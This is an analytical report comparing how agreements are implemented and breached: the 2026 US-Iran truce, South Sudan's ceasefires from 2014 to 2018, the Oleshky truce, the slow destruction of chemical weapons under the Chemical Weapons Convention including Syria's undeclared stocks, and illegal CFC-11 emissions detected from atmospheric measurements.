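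The Guards contradicted Araghchi by declaring the closure, but he had no authority over them and the council sided with them within a day, so the closure may not have been defiance. The United States could not tell whose statements to rely on. An American official said a "fracture" in Iran's leadership made it pointless to send envoys to the next round of talks, according to Axios' *Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks* (2026). Trump extended the truce anyway. A ship's captain who believed Araghchi on Friday could have come under fire on Saturday, even though no communications had been delayed.

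### From the truce to renewed strikes

Slow orders were no longer the cause of the fighting in May and June. On 4 May, the first day of an American operation in the strait, Iran attacked US Navy ships, commercial vessels and the UAE. Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the top American officer, played down the attacks and said the ceasefire still held, according to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026). Later that month American forces struck missile sites and minelaying boats in southern Iran in what the Pentagon called self-defense. PBS's *US military accuses Iran of ceasefire violation* reported that the Guards openly claimed a retaliatory attack on the air base they said the strikes came from.

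On 3 June drones badly damaged a terminal at Kuwait's main airport, killing one person and wounding dozens, according to *Iran strikes Kuwait's main airport and kills 1* (Gambrell, 2026). The Guards denied firing at the airport and blamed an American-made interceptor that had missed Iranian missiles, WNYC's *Kuwait says Iranian drones hit airport and killed 1* reported. By the Guards' own account, then, Iran had fired missiles eight weeks after its supreme leader ordered every unit to stop.

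The two governments reached a memorandum of understanding in June, but it did not hold. PBS's *United Arab Emirates says it has intercepted an Iranian drone* reports that Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, later said the memorandum had failed to set out a practical and acceptable road map. In the second week of July, Trump declared the ceasefire "OVER" as American forces struck Iran on consecutive nights (Kaur 2026, *How much shooting does it take to end a 'ceasefire'?*). The truce had lasted about three months, and the confusion over orders was limited to the first day or two at most.

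Trump could still stop American strikes at short notice. On 24 July, after 13 days of daily attacks, he told the military not to carry out new ones, partly to give diplomacy more room, according to Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026). At the time it was unclear whether the pause would last more than a day.

In late August the officials dominating Iran's government still opposed concessions, despite fuel shortages and American economic pressure, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 27, 2026* (2026). By mid-November Iran was negotiating while preparing for renewed conflict, and it still wanted recognition of its control over the Strait of Hormuz, according to a summary of the institute's findings in Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026). The two countries thus seem to have entered December without a peace agreement,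 still divided over the strait, which Trump had made the condition of the truce in April.

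## South Sudan's ceasefires, 2014–2018: leaders who could not bind their fighters

South Sudan's leaders promised ceasefires on behalf of fighters they had never fully controlled, whereas Iran chose to let its commanders fire on their own authority. By December 2017 South Sudan's warring sides had agreed to eight truces in four years, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), and violence continued after each one.

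The war began as a quarrel inside the ruling party. President Salva Kiir dismissed his deputy, Riek Machar, in July 2013, and on 15 December a clash broke out in an army barracks in Juba, the capital. Kiir is a Dinka and most of Machar's support came from the Nuer, the country's other large ethnic group, so the fighting soon became ethnic as well. It killed thousands of people in its first five weeks.

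Machar's movement, the SPLM/A in Opposition ("the opposition" below), was a loose coalition. Some of its fighters were soldiers who had defected from the army and were used to taking orders. The rest belonged to ethnic militias, including the White Army, which did much of Machar's fighting but did not reliably obey him.

*Ceasefire Monitoring in South Sudan 2014–2019* (Verjee 2019) is the best history of the truces. It draws on more than 90 interviews and written responses, many from the monitors. Four of the agreements show how the problem changed.

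| Signed | Took effect | First reported fighting | Blame | What monitors could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2014 | 24 January, 8:30 p.m. | The same evening | Each side accused the other | Nothing, as none had deployed |
| 9 May 2014 | Late on 10 May | Dawn on 11 May | Each side accused the other | A few towns; no published finding on 11 May |
| August 2015 | Verjee gives no hour | By October 2015; collapse on 8 July 2016 | Both sides about equally in 2015, more often the government from 2016 | More places than before, but no reliable count of troops in Juba |
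| 12 September 2018 | On signature | The same day | The government at first, then groups that had not signed | Much more, though both armies sometimes kept them out |

### Two truces that failed within hours

Delegates signed the first truce in Addis Ababa, where the East African bloc IGAD was mediating. Under the *Agreement on Cessation of Hostilities* (2014), both sides had to freeze their forces in place 24 hours after signing and stop moving troops or ammunition. Each also had to ensure that every armed group under its "influence, control or/and command" complied.

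The government's chief negotiator, Nhial Deng Nhial, said at the signing ceremony that he doubted this would work. Most of the rebels were civilians outside military discipline, he said, and "an order to stop fighting may not be obeyed" (IPS's *South Sudan's Ceasefire Far from Conclusive* (2014)). He had a motive to say so, since the warning blamed the rebels in advance for any breach. Rebecca Garang, a politician who had stood with Machar before the war, told the BBC that Machar could talk to all his fighters and control them.

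Around the time the truce began, an opposition spokesman said his forces were "fighting almost everywhere", although the clashes he listed had taken place before the deadline. The UN mission reported sporadic fighting both before and after the deadline, according to NDTV. The army said that evening it had no reports of fighting, and the next day it accused the rebels of attacking near Bor and Malakal. Both sides said they were only defending themselves. The opposition spokesman said defense sometimes meant pushing forward to keep up momentum, a definition that would include most attacks.

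The 24-hour gap before the ceasefire took effect may have made things worse. Reeves (2014), in *Final draft of South Sudan cessation of hostilities agreement*, called it unwise while the two sides were still contesting territory in three states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Sudan's government, rebels sign cease-fire accord* (2014), government forces had retaken the last of the major towns the weekend before the signing, and many observers saw that fighting as an attempt to gain ground before positions froze. A day left time for another attack but not enough to get word to scattered militias in a country with few roads and almost no communications.

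The agreement provided for 18 unarmed monitors, and setting up the mission took months. Their first report, IGAD's *Investigations into Violations of the Cessation of Hostilities Agreement in Unity State* (2014), covers fighting that began 79 days after the truce took effect. The opposition attacked Bentiu, a state capital, from several directions and captured it on 15 April. More than 200 civilians died in attacks in and around a mosque and at the hospital. The monitors were based in a UN camp nearby, and at six that evening they still could not say who held the town. They identified the opposition's commander there the next day, but never confirmed who had led the advance from the east.

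Nhial's warning doesn't explain the attack on Bentiu very well. Undisciplined civilians might keep shooting after a truce or loot a village, but they are less likely to converge on an oilfield and a state capital within two days.

In May, under threat of American sanctions, Kiir and Machar met and personally signed the *Agreement to Resolve the Crisis in South Sudan* (2014), which gave them 24 hours to stop all hostile activity. Fighting resumed on several fronts at dawn on Sunday 11 May, hours after the truce began, according to an AFP report in Dawn. The opposition said the government had shelled its positions on Saturday evening (Sudan Tribune's *South Sudan rebels lodge complaint over alleged truce violations*). That may have been before the deadline.

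By 11 May, monitors were working in Bentiu, Malakal and Bor. That day they presented a report on fighting that had ended six days earlier (IGAD, 2014). Their next investigation began on 31 May, so they never published a finding on who broke the second truce.

Macharia Munene, a politics professor in Nairobi, told AFP that both leaders had probably been sincere but that some fighters "didn't get the message". A Western diplomat thought that both leaders still expected to win. Delays in the news reaching fighters could explain shooting on the first day or two, but not the attacks that continued through June, July and August.

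IGAD's *Summary of Reports of Cessation of Hostilities (COHs) Violations* (2014) lists the monitors' first 12 investigations. The monitors blamed the opposition alone in six, the government alone in four and both in two. Two of the investigations were inconclusive about one of the states they covered.

The government had undisciplined allies too. Armed youths loyal to it attacked civilians sheltering at a UN base in Bor in April, and in August a militia called the MDF broke the truce in Maban County. The monitors held the government responsible for the MDF because the militia fell under its "influence, control or/and command". Under that wording, neither side could avoid blame by saying the attackers were not its soldiers.

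### A quieter year, then Juba

In August 2015 the opposition signed a full peace agreement in Addis Ababa, and the government signed it later in Juba. It included a "permanent" ceasefire, the first of the truces to bring a long reduction in fighting. According to Verjee, serious violence between the two sides fell significantly over the next year, although there were still many incidents.

The ceasefire collapsed in the capital, Juba, where a secondary agreement capped the number of troops each side could keep. The government exceeded its cap and greatly outnumbered Machar's men, but the monitors could not establish how many troops it had. Fighting broke out on 8 July 2016. Three days later both leaders ordered their forces in the city to stop, but the war spread across the country over the following year and a half.

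Slow communications and unruly militias explain little of this. Both leaders were in Juba, and the government must have known roughly how many soldiers it had there. Verjee suggests the government's advantage in numbers may have emboldened it to attack.

### Why 2018 went better

Kiir and Machar signed a revised peace agreement on 12 September 2018, and its ceasefire took effect immediately. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on South Sudan* (2018), government troops allegedly attacked opposition bases near the Ugandan border on 11 and 12 September, and fighting in the same region on 16 September killed four government soldiers.

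Peace Accords Matrix's *Ceasefire* summarizes the progress reports that the commission overseeing the agreement published after 15 and 30 days. In the 15-day report, the commission noted fighting in Central Equatoria and Unity states. Kiir reportedly ordered his forces to respect the ceasefire in response to the early violations. By the 30-day report, the monitors had recorded "a marked decline in fighting across the country except in Yei River State", in the far south.

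The report blamed the fighting around Yei on an alliance led by General Thomas Cirillo Swaka, made up of groups that had refused to sign the agreement. The alliance attacked opposition positions from 12 to 16 October. It argued that neighboring governments had imposed the agreement and that the agreement ignored the war's root causes. Better communications would not have prevented these attacks, because the alliance had never agreed to stop fighting.

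Signatories also fought each other near Yei. The UN report describes government and opposition forces clashing about 10 kilometers from the town on 11 and 12 October, before the alliance reportedly attacked in the same area. About 24 civilians died. Signatories also clashed near Wau and in Koch, hundreds of kilometers away.

The number of groups that signed is not enough to explain the wider decline, since violence continued after fourteen parties signed the truce of December 2017. Adding signatories leaves fewer armed groups outside a deal, but it also increases the number that can break it.

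Two other changes probably mattered more. The government had been winning since 2016, so the opposition had less to gain from fighting on. Officers on the two sides had also begun talking directly, and monitors took commanders to joint meetings in Yei, Panyume and Wau. The monitoring reports can't show how much each contributed.

In December, three months after the signing, RJMEC (2018), the commission overseeing the agreement, complained that some commanders still claimed to have no instructions to let monitors inspect their forces. That month government security officers detained, blindfolded and beat three monitors at Luri, near Juba. RJMEC reported that monitors were refused access 31 times in the first quarter of 2019.

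### Weak command, absent signatories and bad faith

When fighters break a ceasefire, their leader may have ordered them to stop and been ignored, or he may be acting in bad faith and have chosen not to stop them. Villagers under attack can't tell which is true, and leaders in both cases have a reason to plead weakness, because it excuses them from blame. A leader's later actions are more informative, because one who meant the order would try to punish the fighters who disobeyed it.

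Neither side did well by that test. In August 2014 forces under the opposition commander Peter Gadet took six monitors and their helicopter crew hostage and marched them across country for about eight hours. One of the six, a government liaison officer, died. IGAD filed a protest but took no substantial action, and Verjee thinks this failure may have encouraged the assault at Luri four years later.

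The monitors' data also suggest that weak command was not the only cause. USIP's *To Aid South Sudan's Cease-fire, Increase Transparency* analyzed more than 100 violations from April 2014 to August 2018. Monitors held government forces responsible in nearly 58% of incidents and the opposition in nearly 47%, with some incidents counted for both. The two sides' shares were almost equal in 2014 and 2015, but from 2016 the government's rose above 60% and the opposition's fell to around 40%. If loss of control had been the main cause, the opposition, which was scattered and losing, should have committed the larger share. The data are patchy because the monitors investigated only some of the incidents they heard about.

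Weak command probably explains many of the smaller clashes. Almost all the incidents were skirmishes that lasted less than a day, as would be expected from local quarrels and chance meetings between patrols. The monitors thought one clash near Bentiu in June 2014 was a chance meeting of this kind (IGAD's *Investigations into Violations of the Cessation of Hostilities Agreement* (2014)).

Slow reporting made it harder to tell these causes apart. In 2014 the monitors took an average of 10 days from the end of an incident to submit a report. The average was 16 days in 2015, more than 100 in 2016, about 49 in 2017 and about 33 in the first eight months of 2018. IGAD's lead mediator also kept the early reports from the public, and one former observer estimated that a chairman of the mission had rejected 30% of drafts, most of which blamed the government.

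### Ceasefires in 109 civil wars

South Sudan's string of broken truces was not unusually long. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2023) counts 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, or about 20 per conflict. The count includes one-sided declarations and verbal deals as well as written agreements. In a typical year, about a third of ongoing civil conflicts have at least one ceasefire, according to *Understanding Ceasefires*.

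*Costs and Cover* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) uses the same dataset to compare each pair of opponents with itself over time. It finds that ceasefires are more likely when violence is intense and when mediation gives leaders political cover. Ceasefires are also common in a conflict's first month, after which it takes four years on average for the chances to rise again (ETH Board, *Why conflict parties cease fighting*). South Sudan's first two truces fit the finding about violence and mediation, since both came amid heavy fighting and strong foreign pressure.

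This pattern makes it hard to measure whether ceasefires work. If parties sign in their bloodiest months, violence will often fall afterward even if the agreement does nothing, because an extreme month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Foreign pressure can make ceasefires look less effective by producing agreements that neither side intends to keep. Comparing each pair of opponents with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between wars, but not of changes within a war, such as one army starting to win.

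A rebel movement may break truces because it is divided, or it may split because its leader signed a truce that some commanders opposed, as one of South Sudan's opposition alliances did in 2018. A correlation between division and broken truces would not show which came first.

Verjee points out that monitors matter most where a truce is likely to collapse, which is also where the parties cooperate least. Comparing monitored truces with unmonitored ones could therefore make monitoring look useless even if it helped. In theory, monitoring should give the parties more to lose by attacking and keep accidents from escalating. Donors had spent more than $130 million on it in South Sudan, but the people Verjee interviewed disagreed about whether it had deterred anyone there. One political leader did say that "nobody wants to be blamed for fighting".

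### Six quiet days in Oleshky

A recent truce in Oleshky, a Russian-occupied Ukrainian town across the Dnipro River from Kherson, had almost none of South Sudan's problems with command. By autumn 2026, about 2,000 people remained in the town, short of food and medicine. Le Monde reported that Ukrainian and Russian military intelligence negotiated for several months, according to Lidovky.cz's *Rusko během příměří v Oleškách nezahálelo*.

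The truce began at 3 a.m. on 27 October, with almost no implementation lag. Half an hour earlier, the two sides had opened a permanent line and each had confirmed it was ready. They stayed in touch through the first hour and then checked compliance every two hours, with one named monitor on each side (Interfax-Ukraine's *Lubinets*). When the truce expired late on 1 November, almost 800 people had left the town, and both sides said nobody had violated it.

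The next day Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia had used the pause to rotate units, strengthen positions, extend anti-drone defenses along the roads and bring in ammunition. Ukrainian troops had recorded this during the truce, according to Babel's *The regime of silence has ended in Oleshky*. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said he had no details but assumed that Ukraine had regrouped too, and called this standard practice (Yeshiva World News' *TRUCE ENDS* (2026)).

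Boserup, who writes on the law of armistices, argues that both Ukrainian statements could be true because the agreement stopped only the firing. But Dmytro Lubinets, the Ukrainian human rights commissioner, said the document expressly barred both sides from deploying or moving military equipment. His account is more direct, since he helped organize the operation. If he is right, the ban would have covered trucks and guns, but perhaps not fresh soldiers and ammunition. Ukraine may also have noticed breaches and said nothing about them until the civilians were out.

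On either reading, the truce achieved its humanitarian purpose but did not freeze the military situation. South Sudan's first truce had banned troop movements and resupply, but nobody was in place to check. At Oleshky the two sides could easily confirm every two hours that the shooting had stopped. Tracking movements on the roads behind the town would have taken drones or inspectors, but the truce provided for one monitor on each side.

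## The Chemical Weapons Convention: ten years allowed, twenty-six taken

The United States and Russia took decades to comply with the ban on chemical weapons, although both had agreed to it and had little military use left for the weapons. Their own armies guarded the stockpiles, so they could not blame their fighters for the delay, as South Sudan's leaders could when a truce failed. The work was slow because they had to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve and blister agents, much of it packed into shells and rockets, without poisoning anyone.

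States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and members must destroy any they own. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, and members then had ten years to finish. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends out the treaty's inspectors, reported that the United States destroyed the last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). That was 26 years after the treaty entered into force and 30 years after it was signed.

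### The schedule and the record

Each member had to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. The treaty's annex on verification, OPCW's *A. Declarations*, requires the weight of every chemical, the coordinates of every storage site, a map of the bunkers, and the number and size of the munitions. (A draft treaty to halt AI training would allow 120 days for an inventory of chips.) Thirty days is realistic only for a government that has already counted its weapons, but the first members had had four years since the signing ceremony to do that.

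The strictest deadlines covered Category 1 weapons, which use the chemicals on the treaty's most restricted list. Members had to destroy 1% of these within three years of entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all within ten. Russia declared 40,000 tonnes and the United States 27,771 tonnes, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

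| Date | Due by then on the original schedule | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | 1% | 17% | Under 1% |
| September 2003 | 20% | 24% | 1.1% |
| Spring 2006 | 45% | 39% | 3% |
| April 2008 | 100% | About 50% | About 25% |
| April 2012 | 100% | 90% | 62% |
| September 2017 | 100% | Just over 90% | 100% |
| July 2023 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Russia missed the first target and obtained extensions for the 1% and 20% deadlines. The United States was ahead at first, then asked to move its 45% deadline from April 2004 to December 2007, the Arms Control Association reported. The new date fell eight months after the treaty's deadline for destroying the entire stockpile.

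The treaty allowed one extension of the final deadline, by at most five years. In December 2006 the member states granted extensions to South Korea, India, Libya, Russia and the United States, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011). Russia and the United States got the full five years, to 29 April 2012. A year after the original deadline, the United States had destroyed about half its stock and Russia about a quarter, according to The Daily Star's *New 2012 deadline set to rid world of chemical weapons*.

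Official forecasts were too pessimistic about most of the stockpile and too optimistic about the slowest sites, which determined when the work ended. In April 2006 the US defense secretary told Congress that the country would have destroyed only 66% of its stockpile by April 2012, and a Pentagon official expected the work to end in 2017 (Nguyen, in *U.S. Unable to Meet CWC 2012 Deadline*). The United States had destroyed 90% by 2012 but did not finish until 2023.

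In 2004 GAO projected that the United States would finish destroying its chemical weapons in 2014 and Russia in 2027. The United States finished in 2023, nine years later than projected, and Russia in 2017, ten years earlier. GAO had extrapolated from the plants then running or under construction. The State and Defense Departments objected that Russia might build more plants, which it did.

Russia had destroyed about 25,000 tonnes of chemical weapons by the 2012 deadline, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Destroys 62% Of Its Chemical Weapons*. It destroyed the remaining 15,000 in under five and a half years, or about 2,800 tonnes a year. The United States had about that much left in total in 2012, and took eleven years to destroy it.

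### Why it took so long

The convention prohibits members from dumping chemical weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits, the cheap methods that armies had used before. Members must destroy the weapons in plants designed for the job. Congress also barred the US Army from moving chemical weapons across state lines, so nearly every depot needed its own plant.

Inspection added some months for each new plant. The OPCW had to draft an inspection plan at least 270 days before destruction began and visit the plant at least 240 days before. Inspectors then needed access for the last 60 days before destruction to install and test their equipment. These steps could overlap with construction, so they explain little of the 16-year delay.

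In the United States, much of the delay came from local opposition to incineration. The army had planned to burn its stockpile, but people living near the depots at Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, near Richmond, Kentucky, feared the emissions, and Congress told the army to look for alternatives. In 2000 the Arms Control Association reported that this search would make two American sites miss the 2007 deadline. The army eventually chose to neutralize the agents chemically. The 10% of the stockpile left in 2012 was at Pueblo and Blue Grass, where the main plants started work in 2016 and 2019.

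The residents had a fair case. They would have borne the consequences of an accident, while a few more years of delay did little harm to other countries as long as inspectors were counting the weapons. But waiting was also dangerous, because old munitions leak and have to be guarded.

Russia's main problems were money and planning. By late 2003 foreign donors had obligated about $585 million for destroying Russia's weapons, while Russia had spent about $95 million, by GAO's figures. GAO also said Russia had no credible plan with detailed costs and dates. At Shchuchye, in western Siberia, construction of an American-funded plant to destroy nerve agents began 11 years after the United States and Russia first agreed to build it.

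In March 2006 Russia had finished two destruction plants and needed five more, GAO (2006) reported. As more plants opened, the share of its stockpile destroyed rose from 3% that month to 48% by August 2010, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Delays Chemical Weapons Deadline* (2010). The percentage destroyed was a poor guide to progress for most of the first decade, because a country that is building its plants on time will have destroyed almost nothing until they open.

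The percentages also depend on what counts as destroyed. According to the Arms Control Association, in at least one case the OPCW gave Russia credit after it had neutralized the agent but before it had burned the toxic liquid left over, and Iran objected to such credit. Some of Russia's interim figures may therefore be a little higher than the share it had irreversibly destroyed.

### A treaty that met its deadline

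The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that governments can disarm much faster when the weapons are easier to destroy. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two sides signed it in December 1987, and it took effect in June 1988. Within three years they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

Crews could blow up a missile, burn out its engine, crush it, or in some cases launch it. The treaty also let the owner first remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance system, so neither country had to dispose of any plutonium. The chemical treaty banned the poison itself, so owners could not remove it and keep it.

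The comparison with the INF Treaty is imperfect because the Soviet Union of 1988 had a functioning defense budget, while Russia in the 1990s often could not pay its soldiers. But a lack of money can't explain the American delay, and the United States had met the INF deadline without trouble.

### Guarding weapons that still existed

During a long interval, each side may worry that the other will change its mind and keep its weapons. The convention therefore put the stockpiles under inspection years before anyone could destroy them. From the day a government submitted its declaration, it could move chemical weapons out of storage only to destroy them. It could maintain them, but not refill them or alter their design.

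Inspectors followed the weapons through each stage:

1. Soon after the declaration, they checked the stock against it, with seals on the stores to reveal any removal during the count.
2. They returned at times the government could not predict, with 48 hours' notice. They chose which items to examine, and could mark munitions for sampling with tags that showed any tampering.
3. The government told them at least four hours before a shipment left for a destruction plant, and they counted it again on arrival.
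4. At the plant they had access throughout the destruction phase, and watched the process in person and through their own instruments.

Seals and tags shortened the time needed to detect a government taking its weapons back, though they could not prevent it. Inspectors would probably notice missing shells at their next visit, if not sooner, so a government cheating with its declared stock would have had to do so more or less openly.

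This helps explain why the United States kept destroying its weapons when Russia fell behind. By September 2003 the United States had about 21,000 tonnes left and Russia about 39,600. Russia's stockpile had been about 1.4 times the American one when the treaty began, and was now nearly 1.9 times as large. Washington responded by paying for part of Russia's program. It could be patient because it considered its own chemical weapons obsolete and didn't need them to deter Russia's. If the weapons had been decisive in war, a widening gap would have been much harder to accept, even with inspectors present.

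The arrangement also had drawbacks. GAO worried that thieves could reach Russia's stocks while they awaited destruction. The longer the old stockpiles lasted, the less time inspectors had to check that factories weren't producing new weapons. Between 1997 and 2003 they carried out nearly 1,600 inspections, more than half of them at military sites, and visited only 514 of the 5,460 commercial chemical facilities that members had declared.

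By late 2011, Libya, Russia and the United States were clearly going to miss the extended deadline, and the treaty allowed no further extension. In OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the member states accepted that the reasons for the delay were unrelated to the three countries' commitment to disarm, and imposed no penalty. Each country had to name a new completion date, report on its progress at every regular session of the OPCW's Executive Council, and invite council members to see the plants. The inspectors stayed, and the OPCW's director-general used their findings to write separate reports, so nobody had to rely only on what the three governments reported.

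### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Ships carried the chemicals abroad in 2014 for other countries to destroy. Syria got rid of its *declared* stock far faster than the United States or Russia did, partly because it didn't have to build destruction plants.

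But the declaration was incomplete. By 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times, and 20 questions about it were still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The OPCW found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine on its own people. One of the sarin attacks, on the town of Khan Sheikhoun, took place in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it still had. Syria did none of what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

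Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Inspectors begin visiting suspected sites |
| January 2026 | They visit sites near Aleppo; 75 undeclared cylinders have disappeared from one location |
| 17 March 2026 | The OPCW's staff leave Syria because of threats in the region |
| May 2026 | Inspectors, now back, find dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets |
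| June 2026 | Syria declares another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents |
| 9 July 2026 | Syria regains its rights in the OPCW |
| August 2026 | Inspectors verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs |
| Early November 2026 | A team identifies equipment probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons |

On 24 November, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told OPCW member states that the 42 bombs were the first Syrian chemical weapons whose destruction the organisation had verified since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The bombs were empty, judging by the American statement in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Syria destroyed them about three months after inspectors found them. If Syria already owned them when it joined the convention,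 the bombs took more than twelve years to find.

In May 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised since 2014 were still open, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in the program. Inspectors had visited just over 20 locations in 14 months, and at that pace they would need four or five more years to visit the rest. Dallafior has since agreed with Syrian ministers to speed up the work, but land mines, damaged buildings and missing records will slow it.

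### Late stocks and hidden stocks

When Syria joined the convention in 2013, the United States still had more than twice as much chemical agent left to destroy as Syria declared. But Syria's undeclared weapons were the greater danger, because nobody outside Assad's government knew how much it had kept. Inspectors knew where the American shells were and were monitoring their destruction, so giving the United States more time was reasonable. More time would not have helped with weapons Syria refused to admit it had.

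The standard measure of progress also hides the difference, because it divides the amount destroyed by the amount declared. A country that conceals half its stock can report 100% after destroying the other half. The July 2023 milestone covers only declared stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, Russian operatives used the nerve agent Novichok in England, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, a British government speech of November 2026. Russia denies this.

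To find hidden stocks, a member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government can't refuse, and the Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The government may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

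No member had asked for a challenge inspection by December 2003, according to GAO, and none seems to have done so since. In 2001 the US State Department judged that China, Iran, Russia and Sudan had not fully declared their programs, but the United States did not request a challenge inspection of any of them. A member that requests an inspection has to reveal some of its intelligence. If the accused uses the four and a half days to move the evidence, a clean result will make it look innocent. The accused can also demand inspections in return. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but we can't tell that from the lack of requests.

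In Syria, members relied on a standing team of OPCW experts to question the declaration and on investigations of past attacks. Access to the undeclared sites improved only when the government changed. Libya had similarly hidden shells filled with mustard agent, and declared them in 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi.

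## CFC-11 in eastern China: a ban broken by small factories

While Syria's government hid its weapons from inspectors, the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, apparently came from small factories that were also breaking Chinese law. Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air, and they needed more than five years to be sure enough to publish.

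### A ban that had to reach every foam maker

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a liquid that boils at about room temperature. Manufacturers used it in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. When they mixed the two ingredients of polyurethane, heat from the reaction turned the CFC-11 to gas, which filled the foam with bubbles. Once it escapes, the gas lasts about 50 years in the air. Some of it reaches the stratosphere, where it releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops.

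Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Industrialized countries ended CFC production first, and developing countries had until 2010. According to Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, China announced that it had stopped making and importing CFCs in July 2007, two and a half years early. World emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and had fallen to about 54,000 by the 2000s.

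Beijing could close the licensed chemical plants, but the ban also depended on compliance by unlicensed producers, the traders who blended their CFC-11 into foam ingredients, and a great many foam makers. Each government reports its own country's production to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, so the figures omit any plant the government doesn't know about. Because nobody had declared these plants, inspectors couldn't count them as they could the declared stocks of chemical weapons.

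The treaty also made cheating more tempting. The main legal substitute, HCFC-141b, damages ozone too, so the Protocol is phasing it out. China was cutting use of HCFC-141b while stricter energy rules and a growing trade in chilled food increased the demand for insulation. Some manufacturers told The New York Times that they had turned to illegal CFC-11 because HCFC-141b was scarce and expensive.

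### From air samples to emissions

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air in flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites. Six sites also have instruments that analyze the air on the spot several times a day. The sites are far from industry so that they measure the background level of a gas instead of one factory's plume.

If $G$ is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, $\Delta G$ its change over a year and $\tau$ the gas's average lifetime, then the year's emissions are

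$$E = \Delta G + \frac{G}{\tau}.$$

The second term is the amount that natural processes destroy in a year. In 2016 the air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, about 92,000 tonnes would break down in a year. But the concentration was falling by only 1.0 part per trillion a year, or about 23,000 tonnes, so factories, buildings and old appliances must have released about 69,000 tonnes a year to make up the difference. If the concentration had still been falling by 2.1 parts per trillion a year, as it did from 2002 to 2012, the same calculation would give emissions of 44,000 tonnes.

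*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that average emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012, an increase of 25 ± 13%.

The method's weak point is its estimate of how much CFC-11 is destroyed. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, and the exchange of air with the lower atmosphere varies from year to year, which can look like a change in emissions. Montzka and colleagues checked this with three-dimensional atmospheric simulations and concluded that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their estimate. But constant emissions could not account for the slowdown in CFC-11's decline in the simulations.

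Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The gap between CFC-11 levels in the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as would be expected if emissions had risen in the north, where most industry is. And from 2013 onward, autumn air reaching the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii carried extra CFC-11 whenever it carried extra amounts of other industrial gases common in eastern Asia, a correlation that had not existed before.

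### Two years of doubt

NOAA's scientists had seen the slowdown in CFC-11's decline by 2016. That spring, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract, *On the Uneven Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, that since reported production was essentially zero, "it seems improbable that this anomaly is due to increased emissions". In slides from their talk, they put the apparent increase in emissions at 30% and called it very difficult to understand given past compliance with the Protocol. A year later, Montzka and colleagues still described the cause as unclear.

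Their caution was reasonable, because natural variation in air exchange could shift the estimate by about as much as the increase they were trying to explain. But they also treated governments' reports of zero production as evidence against a measurement that suggested those reports were wrong, and the treaty's good record made its first serious breach harder to believe.

### Why old foam hid the new gas

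CFC-11 from a 1970s refrigerator is identical to CFC-11 made in 2015. In 2008, existing products, mostly foams, still held about 1.4 million tonnes, which scientists call the *bank*. The unexplained emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year were less than 1% of the bank, so a modest error in the estimated leak rate could have accounted for them.

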